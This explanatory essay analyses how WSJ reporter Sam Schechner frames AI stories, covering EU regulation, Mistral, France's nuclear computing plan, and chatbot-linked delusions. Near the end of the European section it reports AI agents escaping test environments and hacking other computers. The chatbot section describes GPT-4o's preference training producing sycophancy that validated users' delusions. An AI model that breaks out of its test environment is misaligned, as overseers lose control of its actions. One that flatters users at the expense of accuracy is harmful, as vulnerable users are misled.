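# Recurring Themes and Framing in Sam Schechner's AI Coverage

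## Schechner's beat and how to read the articles

Sam Schechner is a technology reporter in The Wall Street Journal's Paris bureau. His articles on artificial intelligence cover the European Union's efforts to regulate the technology and build its own AI industry, the lobbying around both, people harmed by chatbots, and the possibility that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. Most are news reports, and he has written many of them with colleagues.

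Before he covered AI, Schechner reported from Paris on European regulation of large technology companies, most of them American. He also spent years covering how social media affects its users. *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Journal's entry in the Online Journalism Awards, describes how he and Julie Jargon, the paper's Family & Tech columnist, had both covered the damage that TikTok, Instagram and similar apps can do, particularly to teenagers. The rise of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, gave them both a new subject. In 2025 they worked with the data reporter Sam Kessler on a series about users who became delusional during long chatbot conversations, which became a finalist in technology reporting. A reporter with that history probably already has some questions in mind, such as how long people spend with the product and what the company knew about its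 effects.

Schechner's public profile outside the paper is thin and mostly about work. On Bluesky, he describes himself as a tech reporter and adds that all his copy is "human-generated". His posts there link to a December 2024 article on the Anthropic team that tests the company's models for catastrophic abilities, and to a February 2025 exclusive on French plans for AI computing powered by nuclear plants. He also mentions a small role in the Journal's Pulitzer Prize-winning series on Elon Musk. In May 2025 he went on New York public radio to talk about feeling dumber from relying on AI and what he had done about it, according to *Sam Schechner*, WNYC's list of his appearances. He has therefore spoken publicly as a user of AI products, but this doesn't show what he thinks of the AI Act.

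### The two European laws behind the coverage

Much of the European reporting is written for readers who already know two laws. The older is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. According to Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, it has applied since 25 May 2018 to organisations active in the EU and gives people more control over their personal data. People can complain to a national authority or seek compensation in court. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Council of the EU, and the law also restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU. The GDPR often comes up in articles about chatbots because it covers AI companies that train models on Europeans' personal data or store their conversations.

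The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties according to risk. According to the European Commission, the Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy obligations on "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. Spam filters, video games and most other systems get no new rules. Under separate provisions, makers of general-purpose models, the large models on which products like ChatGPT run, must document them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the maker of such a model must assess and reduce its dangers. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* lists help with biological or nuclear attacks and escape from human control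 among these dangers.

The articles' dates matter because they cover the AI Act at different stages. A story from 2023 about the Act concerns a draft. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and three months later the Commission proposed a package that would loosen and delay parts of the Act. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) noted that the package would also change the GDPR. The amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026 and delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers. A company's complaint about "the AI Act" in an old article may therefore be about a clause that lawmakers later softened or that nobody could yet enforce.

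### What a frame is

Two reporters can describe the same event accurately and leave their readers with different ideas of what went wrong. Media researchers explain this through framing, the selection and emphasis in a text that shape how readers understand an event. In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) identifies four functions of a frame: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgment and suggesting a remedy. In his example, American foreign news during the cold war picked out civil wars abroad as the problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their aggression and recommended support for the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and a single sentence can perform several.

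An invented news item shows how to use the scheme:

> Regulators in Brussels on Tuesday ordered Brindle, a French start-up, to postpone its new chatbot until it passes a safety review. The company, which has 40 employees, said the delay would hand its market to larger American rivals.

The problem is that a small European firm may lose its market, and the cause is the regulators' order. Neither sentence states a moral judgment or a remedy. But the mention of the 40 employees and the larger rivals makes the order look unfair, and most readers would infer that the review should be faster or shouldn't happen at all.

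The framing changes if the first sentence stays the same but the second reports that the chatbot, in a trial last spring, told a 15-year-old how to hide an eating disorder. The problem is now an unsafe product, Brindle is the cause, and the order to postpone, previously the problem, is the remedy. Both versions of the second sentence could be true at the same time.

Entman's evidence that such choices matter came from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when the same option was described as 400 people dying. The effect was strong, but the setting was artificial, because people had almost nothing to go on except the wording. Newspaper readers bring their own knowledge and loyalties,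 and Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone. He also thought that writers frame both consciously and unconsciously. An analysis of Schechner's articles can therefore establish what they present to readers, but it would take other evidence to show what he intended or what readers concluded.

Omission is harder to see than emphasis, but Entman gave the two equal weight. He argued that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, war soon or sanctions first with war probably to follow, but hardly mentioned negotiation between the two countries. Similarly, an article about technology law can look balanced because it quotes one side for strict rules and another for lighter ones, yet leave out options such as public money for independent testing.

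Entman also distinguished scattering opposing facts through a story from offering a second frame of equal prominence. If the first Brindle item ended with a Commission spokeswoman saying that the review protects consumers, the story would include both sides but still be about a start-up in trouble. In *About Us*, as it stood in January 2022, The Wall Street Journal promised everyone involved in an article the chance to comment fully before publication, so a company's denial in the ninth paragraph is close to routine. Readers can better judge the frame by whose experience opens the piece and which facts the reporter states without attribution.

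### Which texts survive, and who shaped them

The Journal keeps most of its articles behind a paywall. Some are free to read as licensed copies, such as the English reprints in the Greek newspaper To Vima. Others are available outside the paywall only in news-agency versions or as a headline and a one-line summary on another site. Aggregators and author pages list only part of a reporter's work, and that part is unlikely to be typical because people share and reprint striking stories more than routine ones. Any count of Schechner's articles on a theme is therefore weak evidence of how often he wrote about it.

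A summary of an article is enough to identify its subject and perhaps its main source, but not to establish what the article left out. A regulator missing from the summary may be quoted in the twentieth paragraph. Licensed copies are much better, though they may carry a different headline or lack a later correction.

Shared bylines are common on this beat, and readers can rarely tell from them who wrote which paragraph. For the chatbot series, the Journal did explain how the reporters divided the work. Jargon interviewed people who had suffered delusions, Schechner talked to academics and medical staff, and Kessler helped him find and collect many public ChatGPT logs. Most articles come with no such account, so "Schechner's coverage" can only mean the articles that carry his name.

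Editors also shape the framing, often through the headline, which is its most visible part. Columbia Journalism Review's *Breaking Right* (2021) drew on interviews with about fifty current and former Journal staff, many of whom complained that editors adjusted the tone of political stories and limited which subjects they could cover. It also cited the media columnist David Carr, who saw ideology entering the paper's coverage in 2009 through "headlines, assignments and editing". Most of this concerned politics and Washington, much of it under an editor who stepped down in 2018, so it is weak evidence about technology reporting from Paris in 2025. It does show that someone other than the reporter can set a story's angle at the Journal.

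One influence on Schechner's framing is the Journal's business focus. The Journal describes its news as information seen through "the lens of business, finance, economics and money", for people who invest, manage or want a career. An article for that audience about a new European law will naturally cover what the law costs companies. The intended audience is enough to explain that framing in Schechner's articles, so it isn't evidence of his own views. An article framed differently, for example around an injured user, is more informative about them.

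### News pages and opinion pages

The Journal's newsroom and opinion section have separate editors, who both report to the chief executive of Dow Jones, the News Corp subsidiary that publishes the paper. The Journal says its opinion section promotes "free people and free markets", and the section is therefore sceptical of EU regulation. Schechner works for the newsroom, so an editorial against the AI Act is not evidence about his reporting.

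The Journal's news and opinion departments have quarrelled in public. In July 2020 more than 280 newsroom employees signed a letter to the publisher complaining of poor fact-checking in the opinion section, and some said sources who doubted the newsroom's independence had refused to talk to them. The opinion editors answered in print that they would not give in to cancel culture. Nieman Lab's *The Wall Street Journal says it wants to help readers identify opinion* (2021) reported that the paper then began a campaign to explain its labels. The Journal's marketing chief said newer readers were less likely to appreciate the difference between news and opinion, which was obvious in print because the two come in separate sections. About three-quarters of subscriptions were digital-only by then, and a reader who follows a link from social media sees a single article with the Journal's name on top.

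Signed columns complicate the division further. In a January 2024 column that To Vima reprinted, the Journal's economics commentator Greg Ip applied to AI the saying "America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates". He argued that Europe may have the trade-off between protecting consumers and encouraging investment wrong, and cited a study that found European venture investment fell relative to America's after the GDPR took effect. The column includes evidence and interviews, like a news report, so someone reading the reprint could easily mistake it for Journal reporting on Europe like Schechner's. But a columnist may openly argue a case that a news reporter has to attribute to somebody else.

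### The OpenAI licence

News Corp, which owns the Journal, also has a commercial tie to OpenAI, one of the companies Schechner covers most. In OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), the two companies announced that OpenAI could show material from News Corp's publications in answers to users and use it to improve its products. The licence covers current and archived articles from the Journal, The Times of London, the New York Post and many others. News Corp also agreed to share journalistic expertise, and its chief executive, Robert Thomson, called OpenAI's team "principled partners".

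Schechner, Alexandra Bruell and Deepa Seetharaman reported the deal in the Journal in May 2024. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) quoted their observation that the terms of such agreements are not public, but that this one was among the biggest so far, if not the biggest.

The Journal discloses the tie inside its articles. A February 2026 article, which To Vima reprinted, covers OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o, a model that many users loved and that doctors had linked to delusions. Partway through, a one-sentence paragraph states that the Journal's owner has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. The article still covers OpenAI critically, reporting 13 lawsuits over suicides, breakdowns and a killing, and quoting a plaintiffs' lawyer who says the company knew its chatbot was killing people.

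The disclosure shows that the Journal's parent company has a financial interest in good relations with OpenAI, and that the paper thinks readers should know it. The harsh article shows that the deal hasn't kept the Journal from criticising OpenAI, but the licence could still have a smaller effect on which stories editors pursue or how hard they press. The Journal says that its newsroom operates independently of the business side, and that its journalists avoid financial entanglement with the people and companies they cover. But here it is the owner that has the financial tie, and a published article can't show what an editor decided not to cover. Harsher or kinder treatment of OpenAI than of Google wouldn't prove much either, because ChatGPT has had more users for longer, which gives reporters more to cover.

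Switching newspapers does not remove the problem. The Associated Press, the Financial Times, Le Monde and the German publisher Axel Springer had all signed licences with OpenAI by May 2024, while The New York Times was suing the company over its use of Times articles, according to the Associated Press report in the Free Speech Center's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp in multiyear deal*. The lawsuit gives the Times an opposing interest. Important stories about OpenAI are worth reading in both the Journal and the Times.

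## Europe as regulator and as would-be builder

Schechner's reports from 2023 generally show Europe writing rules for AI while the United States builds it. Two later articles, about a French start-up and a French computing project, show Europeans trying to build it too. China hardly appears in his coverage. The coverage therefore only partly fits a common reading of it, in which Europe regulates while the United States and China build. That reading is close to a saying Greg Ip applied to AI in his Journal column, "America innovates, China replicates, Europe regulates".

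### The regulator stories of 2023

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. By April 2023, members of the European Parliament were adding rules for generative AI, and the Journal obtained a draft. Developers would have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material used to build their models, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT could be forced to show its sources*, which relayed the Journal's findings.

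The law firm Freshfields published the wording of the clause. The duty applied to companies that make foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots and image generators, and to companies that turn such a model into a specialised generative product. It didn't ban training on copyrighted work or require anyone to pay for it. But songwriters and newspapers that know a company used their work can ask for a licence or sue. Without disclosure, they have to guess from what the model produces. The Tom's Guide headline makes the duty less clear by suggesting that ChatGPT would have to cite a source for each answer.

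The frame is nearly complete in Entman's terms. The problem is the unacknowledged use of other people's work, the cause is AI companies, and the remedy is disclosure. All three came from the lawmakers' draft. The Journal's owner, a large publisher, stood to benefit from such a rule, but any business newspaper would have reported a leaked draft of a major law, so the choice of story isn't evidence of bias. The final Act kept the phrase "sufficiently detailed summary" and extended the disclosure duty to all training content, copyrighted or not.

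The next month's big regulatory story was about privacy and had little to do with AI. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta for the EU, fined the company €1.2 billion under the GDPR for sending Facebook users' data to the United States. The previous record was a €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority imposed on Amazon in 2021. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Fined $1.3B Over Data Transfers to U.S* (2023) opens with the fine and the transfers. Its second paragraph turns to the pressure on Washington to complete a deal that would let Meta and thousands of other multinationals keep sending data across the Atlantic, and its third covers how much large companies depend on these transfers.

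Within three paragraphs, the problem therefore shifts from a company's violation of privacy law to legal uncertainty for business, with a transatlantic agreement as the remedy. The opening doesn't explain how the transfers might affect European Facebook users, although the legal dispute was about whether American intelligence agencies could access their data without adequate safeguards. The emphasis on legal uncertainty and an agreement was useful to the Journal's business readers, since the EU approved a new data agreement with the United States that July.

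Schechner's best-known AI story from early 2023, *Microsoft Plans to Build OpenAI, ChatGPT Features Into All Products*, had no regulator in its headline. Schechner (2023) reported that Microsoft planned to put tools like ChatGPT into all its products and offer them as platforms for other businesses to build on. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the plan in Davos, Switzerland.

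A competition lawyer could have seen a risk in the same plan. Microsoft, whose software already runs in most offices, was going to add one supplier's AI to all of it, and other businesses would then build on that AI. Rival AI companies might struggle to reach those customers. The article's opening presents the plan as product news, with the chief executive as the source, and doesn't mention this risk. A year later, the European Commission said it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI fell under EU merger rules. The 2023 stories, then, treat privacy and copyright as harms because regulators and lawmakers had already named them, but still treat competition mostly as a contest between companies.

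### A French challenger with an American partner

The headline and first paragraphs of The Wall Street Journal's February 2024 profile *The 9-Month-Old AI Startup Challenging Silicon Valley’s Giants* are about a European builder. A year earlier, Arthur Mensch was 30 and worked for a Google unit in Paris. By the time of the profile, he ran Mistral AI, a company he had founded with two friends from engineering school that was worth slightly more than $2 billion. The profile presents Mistral as a challenge to the assumption that the winners in AI will be American giants. Mensch doubted that enormous scale was essential or that the United States would necessarily dominate.

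The two doubts are connected. Training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, and the American giants can afford far more of it than any European start-up. Mistral has a chance if clever methods can produce a similar model for much less money, but not if quality depends mainly on spending, however good its engineers are. That is why Mensch told the Journal that he wanted to create "the most capital-efficient company" in AI, a remark that Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024) quoted.

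In this profile, competitiveness therefore depends on engineering and money. In a column published the month before, Ip blamed Europe's rules for its problem, but the profile's opening contains no complaint about regulation. The European company it describes attracted investors while lawmakers in Brussels were finishing the AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the view that rules alone explain Europe's position.

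However, dependence on American companies is evident from the subheading, which mentions Mistral's partnership with Microsoft. As TIME described the deal, Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its customers and give Mistral access to its computing resources. The deal also reduced Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI. Axios noted that some of Mistral's models were open, meaning that others could download and run them, which balanced Microsoft's bets on closed models. The European Commission soon said it would look at the deal too.

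One reuse of the profile shows how easily readers can separate the start-up's challenge to the technology giants from its dependence on one of them. NetChoice, an American trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, reposted the headline, subheading and first three paragraphs without comment on a website about competition in technology. Those paragraphs are all about the challenge, and only the subheading mentions Microsoft. NetChoice opposes much of the antitrust action against large technology companies, and a nine-month-old rival worth $2 billion is a convenient example of an open market. Someone worried about concentration could use the same article to argue that even Europe's most promising start-up needed a giant's help within a year. The profile was useful to an industry group, but the repost is no evidence that Schechner wrote it with that use in mind.

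Mistral's reputation had slipped by the following year. The Irish Times' *Can Europe break free of American tech supremacy?* (2025) said the company was once seen as a potential global leader, but some now saw it as a sign of how far the EU had fallen behind Microsoft, Google, Apple and OpenAI. That was a little harsh, given that two months later the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that produce advanced chips, led an investment that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Still, the 2024 profile was written at a hopeful moment for the company, and its central claim, that a cheaper approach could overcome the giants' advantage in scale, remained unproven.

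### A gigawatt in France

Schechner's coverage shows Europe trying to build AI as well as regulate it, most clearly in his February 2025 exclusive on France's nuclear plans. His post about the story gives the headline as "France Taps Nuclear Power for New AI Training Cluster." According to the subheading, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to dedicate a gigawatt of nuclear power, roughly the output of one of France's smaller reactors, to one of the world's largest AI-computing facilities.

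The article appeared as Macron was about to host an AI summit in Paris. The Journal described the French project as part of $113 billion in investment that would expand Europe's computing capacity "to rival a vast expansion in the U.S." (quoted in insideHPC's *‘Plug, Baby, Plug’*, 2025). France planned to connect the first 250 megawatts to AI chips by the end of 2026. The Journal compared this with Stargate, the American data-centre project backed by SoftBank and OpenAI, whose first campus, in Texas, would start with 200 megawatts and grow to 1.2 gigawatts.

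Those figures compare a French project with a single American site, which makes France look level with the United States or slightly ahead. Stargate's backers had announced plans to spend up to $500 billion in all, more than four times the whole French package.

France had an advantage in electricity. The Journal reported that the country had 57 reactors at 18 plants, which supplied about two-thirds of its power, and that it had exported its surplus the year before (cited in Nover, 2025, *France’s nuclear power supply to fuel AI*). American developers often had to find new sources of power for their data centres. At the summit, Macron contrasted the American slogan "drill, baby, drill" with his own "plug, baby, plug".

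The developer was Fluidstack, a cloud-computing company based in London, although the headline presents France as the builder. MNI's *France Pledges 1GW Nuclear Power to AI Project*, a summary of the article for financial traders, noted that Fluidstack hoped to start construction in the third quarter of 2025 but still had to secure money and chips. It planned to borrow €10 billion and to use newer kinds of financing in which the chips serve as security for the loan. At the summit, Fluidstack and the government signed a memorandum of understanding, which is usually a statement of intent rather than a binding contract.

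The chips were to come from Nvidia, an American company. Fluidstack planned to house about 120,000 of them at first and 500,000 by 2028, or about two kilowatts of power per chip, including everything needed to run it. At that rate, the ten gigawatts that Fluidstack mentioned as a possibility for 2030 would power some five million chips. Nvidia had assured Fluidstack that it would get the chips it needed, though supply was tight. A separate agreement with the United Arab Emirates included plans for another one-gigawatt campus in France. The article can therefore be read as a story about France using its reactors to catch up, or about a British company with borrowed money hoping to fill a French site with American chips.

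The second story is less visible, probably because of where the news came from. MNI, citing the Journal, attributed the plan to the French government. A government about to host a summit wants the world to see it as a builder, and an exclusive gives a newspaper a reason to publish the plan before anyone has tested it. The Journal did mention the missing money and chips, which a press release would probably have left out. Fluidstack's announcement for the summit focuses on jobs, a net-zero carbon footprint and close to 500,000 processors.

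In the same week, Crellin and Howcroft of Reuters reported that investors and experts said the time it takes to connect a large data centre to the grid could reduce the electricity advantage. Surplus power is of little use to a developer who has to wait years for a connection, and a project that falls behind schedule may also lose its chips to a buyer who is ready sooner.

By June 2026, Macron was looking to a larger backer. Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* reported that he had persuaded SoftBank to invest as much as €75 billion in French projects. The Japanese company also backs Stargate, the project France had set out to rival. The same article described Macron's older ambition of turning France into a "startup nation" as never fully delivered. Announced investment has always been the easy part of this story to report, so the 2025 exclusive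 is good evidence of France's ambitions but weak evidence of what it would build.

### Little about lobbying

The freely available European coverage under Schechner's name contains very little about lobbying by AI companies. The gap is most noticeable in the Mistral profile, because Mensch was a prominent opponent of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. According to TIME, he wanted lawmakers to regulate how people use such models rather than the models themselves. He also opposed limits on developers' freedom to share their work.

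There is a reasonable case for placing legal duties on the organizations that use a general AI model rather than on its maker. The same model can help with a school essay or a medical diagnosis, and its maker can't foresee every use. A hospital that uses it knows the patients and the risks. Documenting a model for all possible uses would also burden a small company with a cost that Google would barely notice. But a hospital can't inspect training data it can't see or repair a flaw inside a model it only rents. If the maker has no duties, each customer has to discover the same flaw separately.

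France took up much of Mistral's argument. In November 2023, together with Germany and Italy, it proposed leaving foundation models to codes of conduct. The final Act kept binding duties but excused the makers of open models from some of the documentation, unless a model was powerful enough to pose systemic risk. Mistral, which had released several open models, benefited from this exemption. The profile appeared less than three months after negotiators settled the main terms, and its opening introduces Mensch as a founder with a theory about efficiency. A reader who stops there, or who finds the story on NetChoice's site, doesn't learn that Mensch was also trying to change the law.

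Other reporters have focused on lobbying. In *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, Meyer (2025) reported in March 2025 that lawmakers who had helped write the Act feared the EU would weaken it under pressure from American technology companies. The headline also makes Trump part of the problem. That account is incomplete, because European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, signed an open letter in July 2025 asking for a two-year pause. Whether a story emphasises foreign pressure or domestic competitiveness depends a good deal on which companies the reporter speaks to first.

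### China's place

Schechner's European stories mostly measure Europe against the United States. The Mistral profile opens with a French company and American giants, and the nuclear exclusive compares a French site with a Texan one. China does not appear as a builder, rival or threat in these passages, and neither story depends on it. It may well come up later in the articles, especially in the 2025 one, which appeared two weeks after a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused American technology shares to fall sharply.

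Another profile of Mensch from the same spring, in The Japan Times (2024), frames the story differently. Its first paragraph describes him as someone European officials are counting on in "a high-stakes match with the United States and China". That opening takes the officials' view of AI as a contest between powers, whereas Schechner's starts from the market. In early 2024, Mistral was competing for Western business customers mainly with OpenAI, Google and other American companies, so a business reporter had little need to mention China when explaining its prospects.

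European policy later moved in a similar direction. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* pointed out that a 2026 package of EU measures took an approach analysts had long recommended for countering dependence on Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Brussels now meant to apply it to dependence on the United States.

### Sovereignty, delay and enforcement

Schechner has covered this change in a podcast rather than a long article. *Do Foreign Governments Need American Tech?*, an episode of The Wall Street Journal's daily news programme, is about France's order that government workers stop using Zoom, Microsoft Teams and similar American tools for video calls and switch to a program the French state had developed. Presenter Luke Vargas interviewed David Amiel, the minister responsible, and asked Schechner what the trend could mean for Silicon Valley.

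Here the French state is a large customer taking its business elsewhere, rather than a regulator or a contender in the AI race. That role doesn't fit the old saying, and it may matter more to American companies than another rule, because a company can comply with a rule and keep the customer. European suppliers had already noticed. The Irish Times reported in July 2025 that the head of the French cloud company OVHcloud was meeting digital ministers from EU countries almost every week.

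Schechner's earlier articles treated reliance on American computing and chips as a commercial matter, but events in 2026 gave governments a stronger reason to worry, because another government might turn a service off. According to the German Marshall Fund, the Trump administration abruptly ordered a halt to non-US nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon's chief executive told officials that researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) recounts that when the Commission presented its sovereignty package in June, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim was that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

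None of the freely available articles known to carry Schechner's byline covers the delay to the AI Act or its enforcement. Accounts elsewhere explain the delay mainly through competitiveness. *Europe Pauses Some AI Regulations* attributed it to businesses and policymakers who argued that the law put European companies at a disadvantage. The Mistral profile and the nuclear exclusive complicate that argument, because the obstacles that stand out in them are a lack of money, chips and scale, which a later deadline for high-risk systems does little to fix.

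The postponement did not change the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can now inspect a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported in August 2026. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of test environments and hacked other computers. Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over such tests because the Act exempts research.

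As in 2023, a European regulator is scrutinizing American companies, but the suspected harm is very different. An AI agent that breaks into someone else's computer is a security problem, which neither the copyright clause nor the Meta fine was meant to address. The Commission also faces a harder choice of penalty. A fine would leave the model on the market, just as the 2023 fine left Facebook available. Restricting the model's sale would protect Europeans from a dangerous product, but also take a tool away from European companies that had come to rely on it and would need a replacement.

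## Harm to chatbot users

Schechner's chatbot articles are mostly about users, the first of whom was Schechner himself. His European stories feature regulators, founders and ministers, but hardly anyone hurt by a product.

### Rusty French

In spring 2025, the Journal published Schechner's essay on how AI was making him stupid, a rare piece about his own experience. He told the story again that May in WNYC's *Overcoming Tech-Induced Laziness*. Schechner speaks fluent French but finds writing it a chore. When his son's basketball coach kept missing games, he had ChatGPT write the complaint, and the recreation centre apologised and found a new coach. Soon he was using the chatbot for texts to his neighbours. After a few months he noticed that he was searching for words, and decided that the tool was "seductive, but also dangerous".

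Schechner's explanation was cognitive offloading, handing a mental task to a tool and gradually losing the ability to do it unaided. He didn't much mind forgetting phone numbers, but writing seemed more essential to him. The essay, as excerpted in the Association for Psychological Science's *How I Realized AI Was Making Me Stupid*, also quotes Robert Sternberg, a Cornell psychologist who argues that AI has already harmed creativity and intelligence.

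On the radio, Schechner described an experiment with high-school mathematics students. Those who could get answers from a ChatGPT tutor did very well in practice but much worse on the final exam than students with a textbook. Another group, whose tutor gave hints instead of answers, did about as well as the textbook group. Schechner concluded that people can use these tools mindfully if they have the self-control. But the students with the hints didn't need more self-control, because their tutor had different instructions. His later articles put much more weight on such design choices.

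### The shared ChatGPT logs

In an August 2025 investigation, Schechner and Sam Kessler covered a far more serious harm. Some people who talked to ChatGPT for hours came to believe they had made a scientific breakthrough or were in touch with aliens. Delusions that appear or deepen during long chatbot use are informally called "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

The reporters analysed 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that users had shared online between May 2023 and August 2025, according to extracts in Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*. They read more than 100 unusually long ones and identified dozens with delusional characteristics. They judged the chats against a pattern that doctors and support groups had described, in which a chatbot validates mystical or pseudoscientific beliefs over a long conversation and the user appears to believe it.

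In one of these chats, a gas-station worker spent almost five hours with ChatGPT inventing a new physics based on "The Orion Equation". When the user wanted a break because the subject was driving them crazy, ChatGPT replied that feeling overwhelmed "doesn't mean you're crazy" and that outsiders had produced some of history's greatest ideas. The user later asked hundreds more questions and, as The Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT* noted, requested a three-dimensional design for a marijuana pipe. The transcript doesn't show whether the user was ill or what happened afterwards.

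The investigation can't show how common such conversations are. Dividing the dozens it found by 96,000 wouldn't give a reliable rate, because nobody read most of the transcripts. Dividing by the hundred or so that the reporters read wouldn't either, because they picked those for their length, and doctors expect the problem in long chats. People also choose which chats to share, and someone who believes they have made a discovery in physics may be keener to share than someone who asked for a recipe. In *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis*, Landymore called the collection a "random assortment", which makes the finding sound much more representative than it was.

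"Leaked" is also misleading. ChatGPT let users create a public link to a conversation, and for a time a checkbox also let search engines list it. Some users who ticked the box probably meant only to show a friend. OpenAI withdrew the option about a week before the investigation appeared. The Journal's reporters thus learned about these delusions through a privacy failure. They quoted people who may have been in crisis and hadn't agreed to take part, which was a real drawback despite the strong public interest in the story.

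In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, where the series was a finalist, the Journal called its investigation the first in-depth look at AI psychosis by a mainstream outlet. That is doubtful, since The New York Times had published a long article in June about an accountant who came to think he was trapped in a false universe. The Journal's method was more original. The Journal also argued in the entry that similarities among the chats prove these "aren't isolated incidents" and point to a risk in the chatbot's basic programming. The similarities suggest a common cause, but the reporters had selected chats that fitted a known pattern, so some resemblance was inevitable.

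The remedies in the story came from the companies whose products were the problem, which were already responding that week. OpenAI acknowledged rare cases in which ChatGPT had missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said it would prompt users to take breaks. Anthropic changed Claude's instructions so that it would point out flaws in users' theories and avoid reinforcing beliefs that seemed to come from mania or psychosis.

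### Patients and percentages

In December 2025, Schechner and Julie Jargon moved from reporting on chat transcripts to reporting on patients. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had treated 12 people in hospital and three as outpatients for psychosis that he associated with chatbots. A doctor who has examined someone can tell delusion from role-play much better than a reporter with a chat log. But one psychiatrist's 15 patients can't show how common such psychosis is, especially if colleagues refer these cases to him because of his interest in them.

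The article's Danish evidence came from a much larger group of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. Researchers searched their records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings, PsyPost reported, and found 38 patients whose chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for their mental health. The search could only find cases that staff had written down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, called the results "the tip of the iceberg", according to Neuroscience News, but said a causal link was difficult to prove. Some patients had used chatbots in ways that might help them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

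The December article put the number of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania in a given week at 560,000. That figure combines OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show such signs with the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* used the same two figures to arrive at over half a million people.

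The multiplication is correct, but the resulting 560,000 is based on OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of illness, whatever the cause, and is easy to misread as the number ChatGPT has made psychotic. Many of these users may have been ill before they first used ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300, so 800 million people chosen at random would include more than two million with it.

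Detection errors matter too when a condition is this rare. If a system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 healthy users, it would raise about 400,000 false alarms a week among 800 million people. It could also miss users who hide their symptoms, and a weekly figure leaves out people who become ill in other weeks. The 560,000 figure is still useful because it suggests how many vulnerable people may be talking to ChatGPT at any time, and therefore how much its replies to them matter.

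### How GPT-4o learned to please

The February 2026 article on GPT-4o's retirement contains the fullest account of one cause of harm, sycophancy. This is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. People involved in training GPT-4o had told the Journal that researchers showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the users' preferences.

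Suppose a user writes that he has found a mistake in Einstein's theory of relativity. The chatbot could call the idea bold and offer to help him publish it, or it could point out an error in his second line. If users choose the flattering answer even slightly more often, training makes similar answers more likely. After millions of comparisons, the model is more agreeable, although nobody told it to flatter anyone. People enjoy talking to it and come back more often, which increases the company's daily users and gives it a commercial reason to continue training the model this way.

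According to the Journal's sources, users' choices went into training, and people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. How much of that growth came from flattery is less certain, because users also prefer clear and useful answers, and ChatGPT gained other features in those years. The model's tendency to flatter is not in dispute. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model extremely flattering, and admitted that the update had also validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. The Journal reported that the earlier version OpenAI restored was still sycophantic. OpenAI says GPT-5 cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to less than 6%.

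When OpenAI (2026) announced that it was retiring GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had taken on the warmth people liked. It didn't mention delusions or suicide. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had cited another reason in internal meetings, that the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm.

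The article opens with Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer, rather than with a victim. He cried when he heard that GPT-4o would be retired, and says it once talked him out of a suicide attempt. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist, says her AI persona made her more confident, and fears that some users could kill themselves after losing theirs. More than 20,000 people had signed petitions over the retirement. The reporters trace both the model's appeal and its dangers to its humanlike knack for bonding with users, without attributing the point to anyone. This makes the article fairer than a simple list of victims but also more troubling, because removing the harmful quality may also remove what helped Estrella.

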